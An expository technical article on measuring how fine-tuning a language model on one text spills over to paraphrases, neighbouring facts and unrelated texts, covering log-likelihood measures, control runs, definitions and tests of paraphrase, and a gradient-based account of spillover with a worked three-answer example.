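# How fine-tuning a language model on one text changes its predictions on paraphrases and other texts

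## Fine-tuning and how its spillover is measured

A language model assigns probabilities to text. Developers first pretrain it on a very large body of writing, then often fine-tune it, which means training it further on a smaller set of texts to add facts or shape how it answers. Both stages adjust the model's weights, the millions or billions of numbers it uses to compute its predictions. Because the model uses the same weights for every text, training on one text also changes its predictions on others.

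Some of those changes are the purpose of the training. A model that has learned a fact should also give it in answer to questions that weren't in the training text. Other changes are harmful, such as when learning a new fact makes the model get a fact about something else wrong. How much the predictions on another text change depends on how similar it is to the training text, whether in wording, meaning, format or apparent author. Finding out which of these similarities matter requires measuring the change in predictions.

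In *Learning a Fact Is Not Learning How to Retrieve It*, for example, Jang, Kim and Lee (2026) fine-tuned models on sentences of the form "The capital of X is Y". They used invented pairs of countries and capitals so that the models could not have learned the answers beforehand. After training a model on one such sentence, an experimenter can test it on five texts.

| Test | Text | What it shares with the training text |
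|---|---|---|
| The sentence itself | The capital of X is Y | Everything |
| A rewording | The city that is the capital of X is Y | The fact and most of the words |
| A list entry | - Capital of X: Y | The fact, in another layout |
| A neighbouring fact | The capital of Z is W | The sentence frame, but not the fact |
| An unrelated sentence | The kettle takes four minutes to boil | Little beyond the language |

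The first row checks that the training worked. The other four are probes in the strict sense, meaning texts the model did not train on. The list entry has the same content as the training text in a different frame. The neighbouring fact uses the training text's frame for different content, so comparing the two helps separate the effect of meaning from that of wording.

### Tokens, loss and the training step

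A model reads text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. At each position it gives every token in its vocabulary a probability of coming next, given the tokens so far. After "The capital of X is", a model that has never met the fact might give Y a probability of 0.02. The probability of a whole text is the product of these next-token probabilities. For any text of normal length that product is minute, so researchers work with its logarithm, which turns the product into a sum:

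$$\log p(x) = \sum_{i=1}^{N} \log p(x_i \mid x_1, \ldots, x_{i-1})$$

This is the log-likelihood of the text. It is never above zero, and the closer it is to zero, the more probable the text. With natural logarithms, the unit is the nat. A probability of 0.02 corresponds to −3.91 nats, and a probability of 0.6 corresponds to −0.51 nats.

Training lowers a quantity called the loss, which for a language model is usually the log-likelihood of the training text with its sign reversed. The gradient is the direction in the space of weights along which the loss rises fastest. A training step moves the weights θ a short way in the opposite direction, and the learning rate η sets how far:

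$$\theta_{\text{new}} = \theta_{\text{old}} - \eta \, \nabla L(\theta_{\text{old}})$$

In practice, a training step normally uses a batch of several texts, so their effects are mixed together. Most optimisers also use momentum, which carries a running average of past gradients into each step and so spreads the effect of one text over many steps. In *How Do Large Language Models Acquire Factual Knowledge During Pretraining?*, Chang, Park and colleagues (2024) inserted passages about fictional entities into the pretraining of an open model, OLMo. The log-likelihood of the inserted facts kept rising for several steps after each insertion. They therefore used the highest value within the next 50 steps, since a measurement after a single step would have understated the effect.

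In supervised fine-tuning, each training example has a prompt and an answer, and the loss usually includes only the answer's tokens. When the training text is a plain passage, the loss includes every token.

Fine-tuning can change all the weights or only a small addition to them. LoRA (low-rank adaptation) keeps each original weight matrix fixed and trains only two thin matrices, whose product is added to it. For a square matrix with 1,024 rows and a LoRA rank of 64 (the width of the thin matrices), this means training about 131,000 numbers instead of just over a million. Jang and colleagues used LoRA with rank 64 in one version of their experiment and changed all the weights in the others.

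### Spillover per text and per token

Spillover is any change on a probe that results from training on a different text. For a probe q with N tokens, the change in log-likelihood is

$$S(q) = \log p_{\text{after}}(q) - \log p_{\text{before}}(q)$$

and the change per token is S(q)/N. A positive value means that the probe has become more probable.

The choice between total and per-token change in log-probability matters when probes differ in length. Suppose training makes every token of every probe 10% more probable, a gain of 0.095 nats per token. A five-token sentence then gains 0.48 nats in total and becomes 1.6 times as probable, while a fifty-token passage gains 4.8 nats and becomes 117 times as probable. Comparing the totals would suggest that training affected the long passage much more, although the effect on each token was the same.

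Length also distorts comparisons between different texts scored by the same model. *Are We Evaluating Knowledge or Phrasing?* (2026), a study of how models score multiple-choice answers, notes that shorter strings tend to get higher totals because they add up fewer negative terms. In one of its Spanish examples, "transmitidos por dos progenitores" scores −19.2 and the shorter "De ambos progenitores" scores −11.7, though the two phrases mean much the same.

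Averaging over tokens can hide a large change in how well the model predicts a fact, because the fact often depends on only one or two tokens. If the log-probability of Y rises by 3 nats and those of the other 29 tokens in a passage stay the same, the average rises by only 0.1 nats per token. Chang and colleagues avoided this by scoring only a target span, the few words at the end of each probe that state the fact. For the capital sentence, this would mean scoring only Y, given the words before it.

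Some studies report a ratio of probabilities instead of a difference of logarithms. In *How new data permeates LLM knowledge and how to dilute it*, Sun, Aksitov and colleagues (2025) trained models on short texts that each contained a keyword, such as "vermilion". They then divided the keyword's probability after training by its probability before, in contexts with no logical connection to the text, and averaged the ratios over those contexts. Such a ratio is hard to interpret without the starting probability. If the probability rises from 0.00001 to 0.001, the ratio is 100, but the model will still produce the word only once in a thousand attempts. The ratio is just 1.8 for a rise from 0.5 to 0.9, after which the model will produce the word nine times in ten instead of five. The difference of logarithms is the logarithm of the ratio, so it has the same problem in a milder form, with values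 of 4.6 nats in the first case and 0.59 in the second.

An average of ratios is even less reliable, because one context can dominate it. If the probability stays the same in nine contexts and rises a thousandfold in a tenth, the mean ratio is about 101, while the average of the logarithms corresponds to a factor of 2. Sun and colleagues did confirm that the keyword appeared more often in generated text when scores were higher, so their measure is related to what the model writes. But a large ratio alone does not show that a model's answers have changed.

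### What the change has to be compared with

The simplest control is a copy of the model that has not been fine-tuned, which supplies the "before" value in the formula. This control cannot show why a probe's likelihood changed. After training on "The capital of X is Y", a model may assign a higher likelihood to a reworded version because it learned the fact, because training made short sentences about capitals more likely in general, or because the other texts in the batch raised that likelihood.

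*Causal Estimation of Memorisation Profiles* (Lesci, Meister and colleagues, 2024) compares a model's score on a text with a counterfactual, the score it would have given without training on that text. The most direct way to approximate the counterfactual is to train a second copy of the model from the same starting weights and in the same way, but with another text in place of the one under study. If a paraphrase of the studied text gains 1.2 nats in the copy trained on that text and 0.9 in the other copy, only 0.3 nats of the gain are due to the particular fact.

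Tian and Rizoiu (2026) show in *Misinformation Without Triggers* how much this second copy can change a conclusion. They trained a model on false statements such as "The capital of France is Berlin", and a matched copy on the true versions. On MMLU, a test of knowledge across 57 subjects, the model trained on false capitals scored 4.39 percentage points below the untrained model, but only 0.31 points below the copy trained on true ones, a difference that chance could easily produce. Nearly all of the drop came from the additional training rather than the falsehoods. For their main experiment, they also repeated the truthful training with another random seed to measure how much two truthfully trained copies differ.

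When a second training run costs too much, researchers can compare texts within a single run. Lesci and colleagues subtract the change on texts that the model did not train on from the change on texts that it did, assuming that both groups would otherwise have changed by the same amount. This works well for measuring memorisation but is risky for measuring spillover, because spillover may have affected the untrained texts, and the subtraction would then remove it.

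Banaei, Shahzad and colleagues (2026) measured that risk in *From Training Exposure to Membership Evidence*. They repeated the last stage of pretraining for the one-billion-parameter OLMo 2 model, replacing 0.135% of the tokens with 7,814 chosen documents. The twin was the developer's original run, which used the same data everywhere else. Scientific papers that neither run had trained on still gained 0.0421 nats per token relative to the twin. Being in the training data added a further 0.0232, little more than half as much. Two runs that differed only in their random seed were 0.0001 nats per token apart on average, with a standard deviation of 0.0075, so ordinary variation between runs does not explain the 0.0421 gain. That gain is the joint effect of thousands of inserted documents, with about 90% of their tokens from scientific papers, so it doesn't show much about how any single document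 would affect other texts.

The same experiment shows why results from short probes need to be averaged over many measurements. Random variation between tokens made up 9% of the variance in the training effect for scientific papers, and 45% for Wikipedia pages and forum posts, which were shorter. A six-token sentence about a capital is shorter still, so Jang and colleagues averaged across 300 facts and, in most experiments, eight training runs.

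Another control uses a different probe on the same model. Ren and Sutherland (2025), in *Learning Dynamics of LLM Finetuning*, fine-tuned models on 5,000 prompts with answers and, for 500 of the prompts, tracked the log-likelihood of 14 kinds of response. Some were rewordings that kept the meaning of the trained answer, and some kept its format but changed the meaning. Others were answers to different questions, or an unrelated sentence with the same number of words. Another was the trained answer with its words in random order. This scrambled probe has the length and vocabulary of the training text but not its meaning. If its log-likelihood rose as much as a rewording's, the model's producing those words more often would be enough to explain the rise. In their runs, the scrambled probe's log-likelihood fell throughout.

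The scrambled probe is an imperfect match for natural answers because scrambled text is very improbable even before fine-tuning. These probes started with log-probabilities of roughly −360 to −440 nats, compared with −100 to −180 for natural answers of similar length. Ren and Sutherland also built a second set of probes in which neither the prompts nor the responses had appeared in the fine-tuning data. Comparing the two sets helps separate the direct effect of training on a response from the indirect effect on responses outside the fine-tuning data.

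### Likelihood, rank and generated answer

Besides the likelihood of a given text, experiments on facts often use two other measures. The first is rank, which records whether the right answer scores highest among a list of candidates. The second is the answer the model generates, typically by greedy decoding, which takes the most probable token at every step. Jang and colleagues used both, checking whether the correct capital came first among 2,000 candidates and whether the model wrote it out exactly.

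Fine-tuning can change an answer's likelihood a lot without changing its rank. In one of the small models that Tian and Rizoiu trained on false capitals, the true capital still outscored the false one in 15 of 33 cases. The ranking was unchanged in those cases, but the false capital's score relative to the true one had risen from −18.4 to −0.15 nats per token, close to zero, where the two would score equally.

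Ranking can also differ from generation because a model can generate text that is not among the candidates. Suppose that after "The capital of X is" the model gives Y a probability of 0.02, a rival capital 0.01 and the word "a" 0.30. Y ranks first, but the model writes "a city in the north". *Right Knowledge, Wrong Answer* (2026) reports a gap of this kind in models that hold both an outdated and a newer answer to a question. With a date placed before the question, the newer answer scored higher in 61% to 81% of cases, depending on the model, but the models generated it in only 1% to 15%. Without the date, one model showed the opposite mismatch, generating the newer answer in 21% of cases although the old one always scored higher. Tian and Rizoiu saw a mismatch in only one direction, with models asserting the false capital while the true one scored higher. Because the mismatch can run either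 way, one measure cannot be safely converted into the other.

Likelihood and generation can also disagree because of how they handle answers longer than one token. To compute a likelihood, the experimenter feeds the model the correct earlier tokens at every position, a procedure called teacher forcing. When the model generates an answer, it builds on its own earlier tokens instead. Suppose the tokens of a three-token answer have probabilities of 0.3, 0.99 and 0.99, each given the correct tokens before it. The average log-likelihood is −0.41 nats, equivalent to a fairly high probability of about 0.66 per token. But if some other first token has a probability of 0.4, greedy decoding picks that token instead, and the two probabilities of 0.99 no longer apply. *The Mirage of Model Editing* (2025) compared the two procedures for methods that rewrite single facts inside a model. Every method did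 worse when the model generated its own answers, and the weaker methods lost the most.

The size of the gap also depends on the model. *Likelihood Ranking doesn't Scale Like Prompting in LLMs* (Bondielli, Passaro and colleagues, 2026) turned multiple-choice questions from ten datasets into sets of plain statements and tested 95 models on whether the true statement had the highest likelihood per token and whether the model chose the right option when asked. Accuracy by likelihood improved only slowly with model size. Accuracy when asked rose steeply, from below the likelihood score in many small models to well above it in large ones. It passed the likelihood score at a smaller size in models with instruction tuning, which is fine-tuning on requests and suitable replies. The paper compared finished models and did not measure spillover, but its results are a reason for caution in applying spillover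 findings from small models to larger ones. Most of the experiments by Jang and colleagues used a model with 410 million parameters, and the largest that Ren and Sutherland trained had 2.8 billion. At these sizes, a probe's likelihood can rise while the model's answers stay the same, and the relation between the two may not be the same in a larger, instruction-tuned model.

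## What makes two texts paraphrases

Measuring how training on a sentence affects its paraphrases requires a definition of a paraphrase, but researchers have not agreed on one. In *Task-Oriented Paraphrase Analytics*, Gohsen, Hagen and colleagues (2024) found definitions ranging from "the same meaning in different words" to "the same situation, described differently", and they warn that results from datasets built on different definitions are not comparable. A loose definition is risky when studying spillover because it may admit a sentence that states a different fact from the trained one.

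### Strict and loose definitions

Under the strict definition, two texts are paraphrases only if each entails the other, so that whenever one is true, the other must be too. *Improving Paraphrase Detection with the Adversarial Paraphrasing Task* (Nighojkar and Licato, 2021) uses this definition. Under it, "Google acquired YouTube" is a paraphrase of "Google bought YouTube", but a summary is not a paraphrase of the full text, because the full text entails the summary but not the reverse. "My dog is sick" is also not a paraphrase of "My chihuahua is sick". *Language Modeling and Understanding Through Paraphrase Generation and Detection* (Wahle, 2025) treats that pair as roughly equivalent in many settings, since the listener usually knows which dog the speaker has.

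Entailment does not apply to questions, which are neither true nor false. This is a serious limitation for fine-tuning research, where the prompt is often a question. *Revealing what benchmark scores hide* (2026) instead treats two versions of a question as equivalent if they "ask the exact same thing", so that swapping them would not change the desired answer. Human judgements on 1,072 pairs matched the study's automatic check 97% to 98% of the time.

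In *What Is a Paraphrase?*, Bhagat and Hovy (2013) argue for a looser notion, the quasi-paraphrase, which has only approximately the same meaning. They disregard differences in tense, connotation and the speaker's attitude, so "cram in" or "might accommodate" can replace "seats" in a sentence about how many students a bus seats. They list 25 operations that produce quasi-paraphrases. Some, such as turning an active sentence into a passive one, preserve the facts, but others change them. For example, "Google is in talks to buy YouTube" counts as a quasi-paraphrase of "Google bought YouTube". If an experimenter trained a model on "Google bought YouTube" and tested it on the other sentence, a rise in that sentence's likelihood would look like successful generalisation, even though the two sentences make different claims.

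To test their list, Bhagat and Hovy applied each operation to about ten sentences and asked two annotators whether the results were paraphrases. The annotators accepted 95% of synonym substitutions and 85% of changes between active and passive, but only 30% of the cases that replaced a machine with its operator, as in "the pilot took off" for "the plane took off". They also accepted 95% of the cases that used approximate numbers, such as "about 25" soldiers for "at least 23", so readers can accept a pair as paraphrases even when an exact fact has changed. Each percentage is based on about twenty judgements, so small differences between them mean little.

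### Sorting paraphrases by what changed

Typologies classify paraphrases by how the two texts differ: in word choice (a synonym), word form ("smiling" becomes "smiled"), syntax (a main clause becomes a subordinate one), discourse (direct speech becomes reported speech), or added or deleted words. An experimenter can use these categories to test, for instance, whether fine-tuning on a text changes predictions more on paraphrases with a new word order than on those with new vocabulary.

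A paraphrase typology classifies how the wording changed, but does not determine whether the meaning stayed the same. *Towards Human Understanding of Paraphrase Types in Large Language Models* (Meier, Wahle and colleagues, 2025) includes an example that replaces "the cargo" with "the explosives" and labels this a swap of words with the same meaning. A reader of the second version learns that the cargo was explosives, which the first does not state, so the pair fails the strict definition.

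Some types of paraphrase also depend on what the reader already knows. Bhagat and Hovy attributed 32% of the changes in a corpus of news sentences to outside knowledge, such as using "Bush" for "the government", compared with 6% in a corpus of multiple translations of the same texts. A language model can connect such a pair only if it already has the relevant knowledge. If fine-tuning on one version barely changes its predictions on the other, the reason might be a gap in its pretraining rather than a limit on how far fine-tuning generalizes.

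### Four tests on six variants

Experimenters commonly judge the similarity of two texts by word overlap, sentence embeddings, entailment classifiers or human ratings. None of these measures uses the model being trained, but experimenters can also compare that model's gradients on the two texts.

Word overlap is often computed as the Jaccard index, the number of different words that two texts share divided by the number of different words in both together:

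$$J(A,B) = \frac{|A \cap B|}{|A \cup B|}$$

"Google bought YouTube" and "Google acquired YouTube" share two words out of four, which gives 0.50.

A sentence embedding is a list of numbers, a vector, that a model computes from a text. Developers train embedding models to place texts with similar meanings close together. The usual measure of closeness is cosine similarity, the cosine of the angle between the vectors u and v:

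$$\cos(u,v) = \frac{u \cdot v}{\lVert u \rVert \, \lVert v \rVert}$$

The cosine similarity of two embedding vectors equals 1 when they point in the same direction. *Choosing a Text Embedding Model* (2026) explains that which texts count as similar depends on how the embedding model was trained. For example, a model trained to match paraphrases will not necessarily place a question near its correct answer.

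An entailment classifier is a model trained to predict whether one sentence follows from another. Running it in both directions approximates the strict definition of a paraphrase. Human raters can also judge whether two texts are paraphrases, either by answering yes or no or by giving a score.

The table applies the four tests to variants of "Google bought YouTube". The overlap scores are exact, but the other columns give expected results, based on how each test treats comparable pairs.

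| Variant | Text | Word overlap | Embedding similarity | Entailment both ways | Human judgement |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Synonym | Google acquired YouTube | 0.50 | High | Yes | Paraphrase |
| Passive | YouTube was bought by Google | 0.60 | High | Yes | Paraphrase |
| Question | Who bought YouTube? | 0.50 | Fairly high | Does not apply | Related, not a paraphrase |
| Reversed order | YouTube bought Google | 1.00 | High | No | Not a paraphrase |
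| Negation | Google never bought YouTube | 0.75 | High | No | Not a paraphrase |
| Translation | Google a acheté YouTube | 0.40 | High if the model covers French | Yes, if the classifier covers French | Paraphrase, to a bilingual rater |

The two false statements have higher word overlap than every true one. Overlap also depends on grammatical form. "Google did not buy YouTube" has the same meaning as the negation in the table, but scores 0.33 because "buy" and "bought" count as different words. Reversing the order does not always change the meaning. "Y is the capital of X" means the same as "The capital of X is Y", and its overlap is also 1.00.

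### Where each test goes wrong

In ordinary collections of sentence pairs, word overlap is a better sign of paraphrase than the table suggests. *PAWS* (Zhang, Baldridge and He, 2019) reports that among roughly 1,000 pairs of questions from the website Quora that contained exactly the same words, 80% were paraphrases. The researchers built a dataset in which word overlap would be less informative. They swapped words within sentences, changing flights from New York to Florida into flights from Florida to New York, for example. They also translated sentences into German and back, which mostly produced true paraphrases with many of the same words. Five people judged each pair. A version of BERT, an early language model, trained on Quora pairs was over 90% accurate on other Quora pairs but only 33% accurate on PAWS pairs made from Quora questions. Adding 12,000 PAWS pairs to the training data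 raised accuracy on the PAWS pairs to 85%, so the model could learn to use word order when the training data required it.

The opposite error occurs when two texts share a meaning but few words. Wahle's example is "Avoid procrastination" and "Stop postponing what you seek to do", which have an overlap of zero. Short answers are especially prone to this error. *Reasoning about Intent for Ambiguous Requests* (2025) gives the example of "Poland" and "The early Polish state", which have no words in common but mean the same thing as answers to one question.

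Sentence embeddings also follow wording closely, although they should handle such pairs better. *Enhancing Negation Awareness in Universal Text Embeddings* (Cao, 2025) compares the headline "Polar bear DNA may help fight obesity" with its negation and with a paraphrase that human raters had scored 0.96 out of 1. Eight of nine embedding models placed the negation closer to the headline than the paraphrase was, and the ninth gave both the same score. This headline is an unfavourable case, since across all pairs that people had rated 0.8 or higher, the embeddings placed the paraphrase closer than the negation about 77% of the time. For pairs rated between 0.6 and 0.8, the negation was closer about half the time.

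Embedding models can score a reversed statement as more similar to the original than a faithful rewording, partly because negating a sentence usually changes a word or two, while rewording it replaces many. Frias (2026), in *Similarity Gates Approve Reversals*, varied word overlap and meaning independently in small sets of sentences. When reversals kept most of the original words and rewordings kept few, every reversal scored higher than every rewording in 13 of 18 comparisons. When both kept about the same share of words, the two best embedding models ranked the rewording above the reversal 79% to 90% of the time. The better embeddings therefore reflect meaning, but differences in wording can outweigh it. With only ten pairs in each condition, the exact percentages are uncertain. *Embeddings for Preferences, Not Semantics* (2026) found a similar weakness using 875 opinion statements, each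 compared with one text that kept its vocabulary but reversed its stance and another that kept its stance in new words. One widely used model, e5-large-v2, rated the text with the same stance as closer in only 26.7% of cases.

Entailment classifiers detect many reversals that embeddings miss, but fail on idioms and background knowledge. The classifier that Nighojkar and Licato used accepted "Fracture a leg!" as equivalent to "Break a leg!". It rejected a pair that differed mainly in adding "Florida" after "Fort Lauderdale", although anyone who knows where the city is would learn nothing from the addition. Nighojkar and Licato also paid people to write sentences that the classifier would accept as equivalent but that a similarity score trained on human ratings would mark as different. Only about 53% of attempts succeeded, so even people find such pairs hard to write. Because the classifier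 supplied the labels, some pairs labeled as equivalent in the resulting dataset differ in meaning.

Human ratings depend on what the raters have to judge. A standard similarity benchmark uses a six-level scale, on which the lowest level means that two texts have different topics and the highest means that they are completely equivalent. Cao points out that the levels in between describe shared topic and detail but don't account for negation, so it is unclear how to rate "The horse is not white" against "The horse is white". Raters can disagree even when they only have to answer yes or no. Zhang and colleagues showed five raters a question about why 20th-century music differs so much from 21st-century music, and the same question with the centuries swapped. Three said the pair were not paraphrases and two said they were.

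Scores from different tests are not interchangeable. In *Prompt Lottery in LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026), an embedding model gave reworded versions of the same instructions an average similarity of 0.93, while three language models rated them 79% to 84% similar on average. A cutoff of 0.9 would admit most of those pairs on one scale and perhaps few on the other. Requiring several tests to agree is safer because they fail on different pairs. *Same Question, Different Answers* (2026) combined human annotation, checks by language models and an entailment filter, and kept a rewording only when all the judges agreed. Such a filter may also discard valid but distant paraphrases.

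### Rewording the prompt, the answer or both

In supervised fine-tuning, the training text has two parts, and an experimenter can reword either of them.

| What changes | Prompt | Answer |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing (training text) | Who bought YouTube? | Google bought it. |
| The prompt | Which company acquired YouTube? | Google bought it. |
| The answer | Who bought YouTube? | The buyer was Google. |
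| Both | Which company acquired YouTube? | The buyer was Google. |

Rewording only the prompt leaves the scored tokens the same, so a change in their log-likelihood shows how far the update carries over to another way of asking. Jang and colleagues did something similar with plain sentences, rewording the words before the capital but keeping the capital.

Rewording the answer changes the tokens being scored, so differences in length and in probability before fine-tuning affect the comparison. The reworded answer also competes with the trained one, because training raises the probability of "Google" as the first word and leaves less for "The". The likelihood of "The buyer was Google" can therefore fall even if the model has learned who bought YouTube. Ren and Sutherland's meaning-preserving probes reworded the answer, so their results are not directly comparable with those of Jang and colleagues.

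Prompts and answers also have different criteria for equivalence. Two prompts are equivalent if they call for the same answer, while two answers need only be equivalent as replies to a particular prompt. For example, "Google" and "Google bought it" both answer the question in the table, although "Google" by itself entails nothing.

### Paraphrases written by a language model

Experimenters often use a language model to write paraphrases, because an experiment may need thousands. The model generates each one from its own next-token probabilities, so the paraphrases share its usual vocabulary, sentence length and punctuation. Wahle notes that machine paraphrases can have predictable characteristics that help distinguish them from human writing. Checking that the paraphrases keep the original meaning does not remove this shared style. In *Prompt Lottery in LLM-as-a-Judge*, for example, human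 annotators confirmed that the reworded instructions kept their meaning, but a single model, Claude 3 Opus, had written all of them.

If one model writes both the training texts and the probes, a gain on the probes may come from shared content or shared style. A control text by the same model on an unrelated subject helps separate the two. Human-written paraphrases of the training texts provide a second check.

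Language models are better at some kinds of rewording than others. Meier and colleagues asked a June 2023 version of ChatGPT to make one specified type of change to each sentence, and had people judge 500 results. It succeeded 82% of the time at changing word order and 78% at replacing a word with one of similar meaning. It succeeded only 46% of the time at changing a word's part of speech, which often means rebuilding the sentence around it, and 38% at changing how clauses are nested. When it failed, it most often made a different type of change from the one requested.

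GPT-4 showed a similar pattern a year later. In *Analyzing the Effect of Linguistic Instructions on Paraphrase Generation*, Vahtola, Hu and colleagues (2025) asked it for 25 sentence pairs for each of Bhagat and Hovy's 25 operations. On average, four annotators judged 85% of the pairs to be paraphrases, but only 70% to follow the requested operation. GPT-4 did well with synonyms and passives. When asked to retell an event from the other party's side, as in changing "buy" to "sell", it sometimes just made the sentence passive. When asked to swap an action for the person doing it, it turned "I love teaching" into "I love teacher". For three of the hardest operations, giving it up to ten more examples did not consistently improve the results.

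The quality of machine-written paraphrases also varies by language. In *PTEB* (2025), a study of embedding models, human raters judged 84% of the French pairs and 70% of the Hausa pairs similar enough to meet the study's threshold.

Newer models may handle the difficult operations better than ChatGPT and GPT-4 did, but a model asked only for a paraphrase can still choose the easy ones. Meier and colleagues suspect that models reuse a few types of change while appearing to vary their wording. Probes made this way would stay close to the training text in vocabulary and structure, so strong spillover onto them would not show that fine-tuning also affects paraphrases that share almost no words with that text.

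## How one training step changes the likelihood of another text

A model's gradients on two texts measure how similar the texts are for that model. They also determine how much a small enough training step on one text changes the likelihood of the other.

### The inner product of two gradients

Call the training text u and the probe o, and write L_u and L_o for the model's loss on each. A plain gradient step on u changes the weights by −η∇L_u. The gradient of L_o gives the rate at which the loss on o changes with each weight. Multiplying each rate by the change in that weight, and adding up the results, gives the approximate change in the loss on o:

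$$L_o(\theta_{\text{new}}) - L_o(\theta_{\text{old}}) \approx \nabla L_o \cdot (\theta_{\text{new}} - \theta_{\text{old}}) = -\eta \, \nabla L_o \cdot \nabla L_u$$

The right-hand side is −η times the inner product of the two gradients. Suppose a model has only two weights, and the loss has gradient (2, −1) on u and (1, 1) on o. At a learning rate of 0.01, a step on u lowers the first weight by 0.02 and raises the second by 0.01. The first change lowers the loss on o by 0.02 and the second raises it by 0.01, so the loss falls by 0.01 overall. This result is a first-order approximation because it assumes that the loss on o changes at its initial rate throughout the step.

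The spillover on o, measured as the change in its log-likelihood, is about η times the inner product of the two gradients. A positive inner product makes o more likely, and a negative one makes it less likely. The size of the spillover depends on the lengths of the gradients as well as the angle between them. A text that the model already predicts almost perfectly has a very short gradient, so there is little spillover between it and other texts in either direction.

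Because the inner product is the same in either order, a step on u changes the log-likelihood of o by about as much as a step on o changes the log-likelihood of u, given the same starting weights and learning rate. The changes in probability can still differ, because they also depend on the starting probabilities. If the training loss is an average over tokens, the symmetry holds for the change in log-likelihood per token, but not for the change in total log-likelihood. For example, a step on a five-token sentence changes the total log-likelihood of a fifty-token passage about ten times as much as a step on the passage changes that of the sentence.

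If training on one form of a fact makes a second form more likely, but training on the second does not make the first more likely, the first-order effect of a single plain step cannot be the explanation, because that effect is symmetric. The difference must come from something else, such as the accumulation of many steps, the optimiser or how the experimenter scored the answers.

### From a gap on one text to a change on another

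The inner product is a single number, so it doesn't show why training on one text affects another. Ren and Sutherland break the effect into three factors by looking at the last stage of the computation. A language model first gives each token in its vocabulary a score, called a logit. The softmax function then turns the logits z into probabilities π that add up to one:

$$\pi_i = \frac{e^{z_i}}{\sum_j e^{z_j}}$$

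For an answer of one token, a plain step on prompt x_u with answer y_u changes the log-probabilities of all possible answers to another prompt x_o by

$$\Delta \log \pi(\cdot \mid x_o) = -\eta \, A(x_o) \, K(x_o, x_u) \, G(x_u, y_u) + O(\eta^2)$$

The last term is an error that shrinks with the square of the learning rate. The three factors are easiest to read from right to left, the order in which they act.

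G is the model's prediction on the training text minus the target, with one entry per token in the vocabulary. The entry for the trained token is the model's probability for that token minus one, and every other entry is the model's probability for the corresponding token. G is zero when the model already predicts the trained token with certainty.

The size of G depends on how little probability the model gives the right token and on how it spreads the rest over the wrong ones. Ren, Deng and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Dynamics of Continual Learning*, measure it by the squared length of G, which is at most 2. This value is close to 1 if the model spreads its probability thinly over the whole vocabulary, and 1.96 if it gives 0.99 to one wrong token and 0.01 to the right one. To test what the tokens with the largest values contribute, they skipped them while fine-tuning models on GSM8K,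 a set of mathematical word problems. Skipping tokens above 1.5 or 1.8 changed scores on the problems by at most 2.6 percentage points and reduced damage to the models' other abilities. Skipping all those above 1.0 prevented much of the learning.

The empirical neural tangent kernel, K, describes how changing the logits for the training text changes the logits for the probe. Its entry in row i and column j is the inner product of the gradient of logit i on the probe and the gradient of logit j on the training text. For a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, K has 2.5 billion entries for a single pair of positions, so researchers rarely compute all of it. The inner product of the loss gradients for the two texts gives the combined effect without computing K.

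The similarity that K measures depends on the model's weights and may not match a reader's judgement. Ren and Sutherland illustrate this with a small network that recognises handwritten digits. A training step on an image of a 4 raises the probability of "4" for other images of 4s, but also for images of 9s, which look similar. It has little effect on images of digits that look different.

A converts changes in logits into changes in log-probabilities. It depends only on the model's current predictions for the probe. Its effect is to subtract from each logit's change the average change, weighted by those predictions:

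$$\Delta \log \pi_i \approx \Delta z_i - \sum_j \pi_j \, \Delta z_j$$

An answer therefore becomes more likely only if its logit rises by more than the average. If every logit rises by the same amount, no probability changes. In *Learning Dynamics of Deep Learning*, Ren (2025) calls the three factors normalisation (A), similarity (K) and prediction gap (G), and compares G to a force that the other two transmit to the probe.

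This form keeps the symmetry of the inner product. The row of A for a given answer is a vector with a one in that answer's place and zeros elsewhere, minus the model's probabilities. This is the gap G for that answer with its sign reversed. So the formula uses K to combine a gap on the training text with a gap on the probe.

### A worked example with three answers

We can compare the approximation with the exact result in a very small model. Suppose the model chooses among three answers and represents each input by a unit-length feature vector. Each answer has a weight vector, and its logit is the inner product of that vector with the input's feature vector. All the weights start at zero, so each answer has a probability of one third.

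Each logit depends only on its own answer's weights. K is therefore the identity matrix multiplied by s, the inner product of the two inputs' feature vectors. After one step on an input with the first answer as the target, at a learning rate of 1, the logits on any input are 2s/3 for the trained answer and −s/3 for each rival. Their average under the starting predictions is zero, so A leaves them unchanged, and they are also the first-order changes in log-probability. The exact gain for the trained answer is

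$$\log 3 - \log\left(1 + 2e^{-s}\right)$$

The table shows both results for the trained input, a paraphrase with s = 0.8 and an unrelated input with s = 0.

| Input | s | First-order gain (nats) | Exact gain (nats) | Probability of trained answer afterwards | Probability of each rival afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trained input | 1 | 0.667 | 0.547 | 0.576 | 0.212 |
| Paraphrase | 0.8 | 0.533 | 0.457 | 0.527 | 0.237 |
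| Unrelated input | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.333 | 0.333 |

The approximation is too high because a log-probability rises more slowly as the probability approaches one. As the trained answer's logit increases relative to the other logits, its log-probability rises at a rate equal to one minus its probability. On the trained input, that rate falls from 0.667 to 0.424 during the step, but the first-order formula uses the starting rate throughout. The logits add no error here because they are linear in the weights, but in a real network they are nonlinear and also contribute error.

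This levelling off also makes the paraphrase look closer to the trained input than it is. To first order, the paraphrase's gain is 80% of the trained input's, which matches the similarity between them. In the exact calculation it is 84%, and after a second step it is 87%. The percentage rises because both gains are approaching the same ceiling, log 3, which corresponds to a probability of one. Comparing gains late in training can therefore understate how differently the model treats two texts.

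The change also depends on the model's current prediction for the probe. If the model already gave the trained answer a probability of 0.98 on the paraphrase but was still undecided on the training input, the answer's log-probability on the paraphrase would rise by only about 0.016 nats instead of 0.533. Training on the paraphrase instead would raise the answer's log-probability on the original by the same amount, because the model's prediction on the text being trained would already be close to the target.

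The calculation depends on the inputs' features, not their meaning, so it also applies if the second input is a neighbouring fact whose features have an inner product of 0.8 with those of the trained input. If that fact's correct answer is one of the rivals, the step lowers its probability from 0.333 to 0.237. Whether fine-tuning spreads to rewordings without damaging neighbouring facts depends on how well the model's features separate the two kinds of input.

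### Why other answers lose probability

The rivals lose probability in this example because the three probabilities must add up to one. *A Common Pitfall of Margin-based Language Model Alignment* (2024) covers the general case of M equally likely answers. The trained answer's log-probability changes in proportion to (M − 1)/M, and each rival's in proportion to −1/M. With three answers, these factors are 0.667 and −0.333, as in the example. With 50,000 equally likely tokens, the factor for each rival is only −0.00002.

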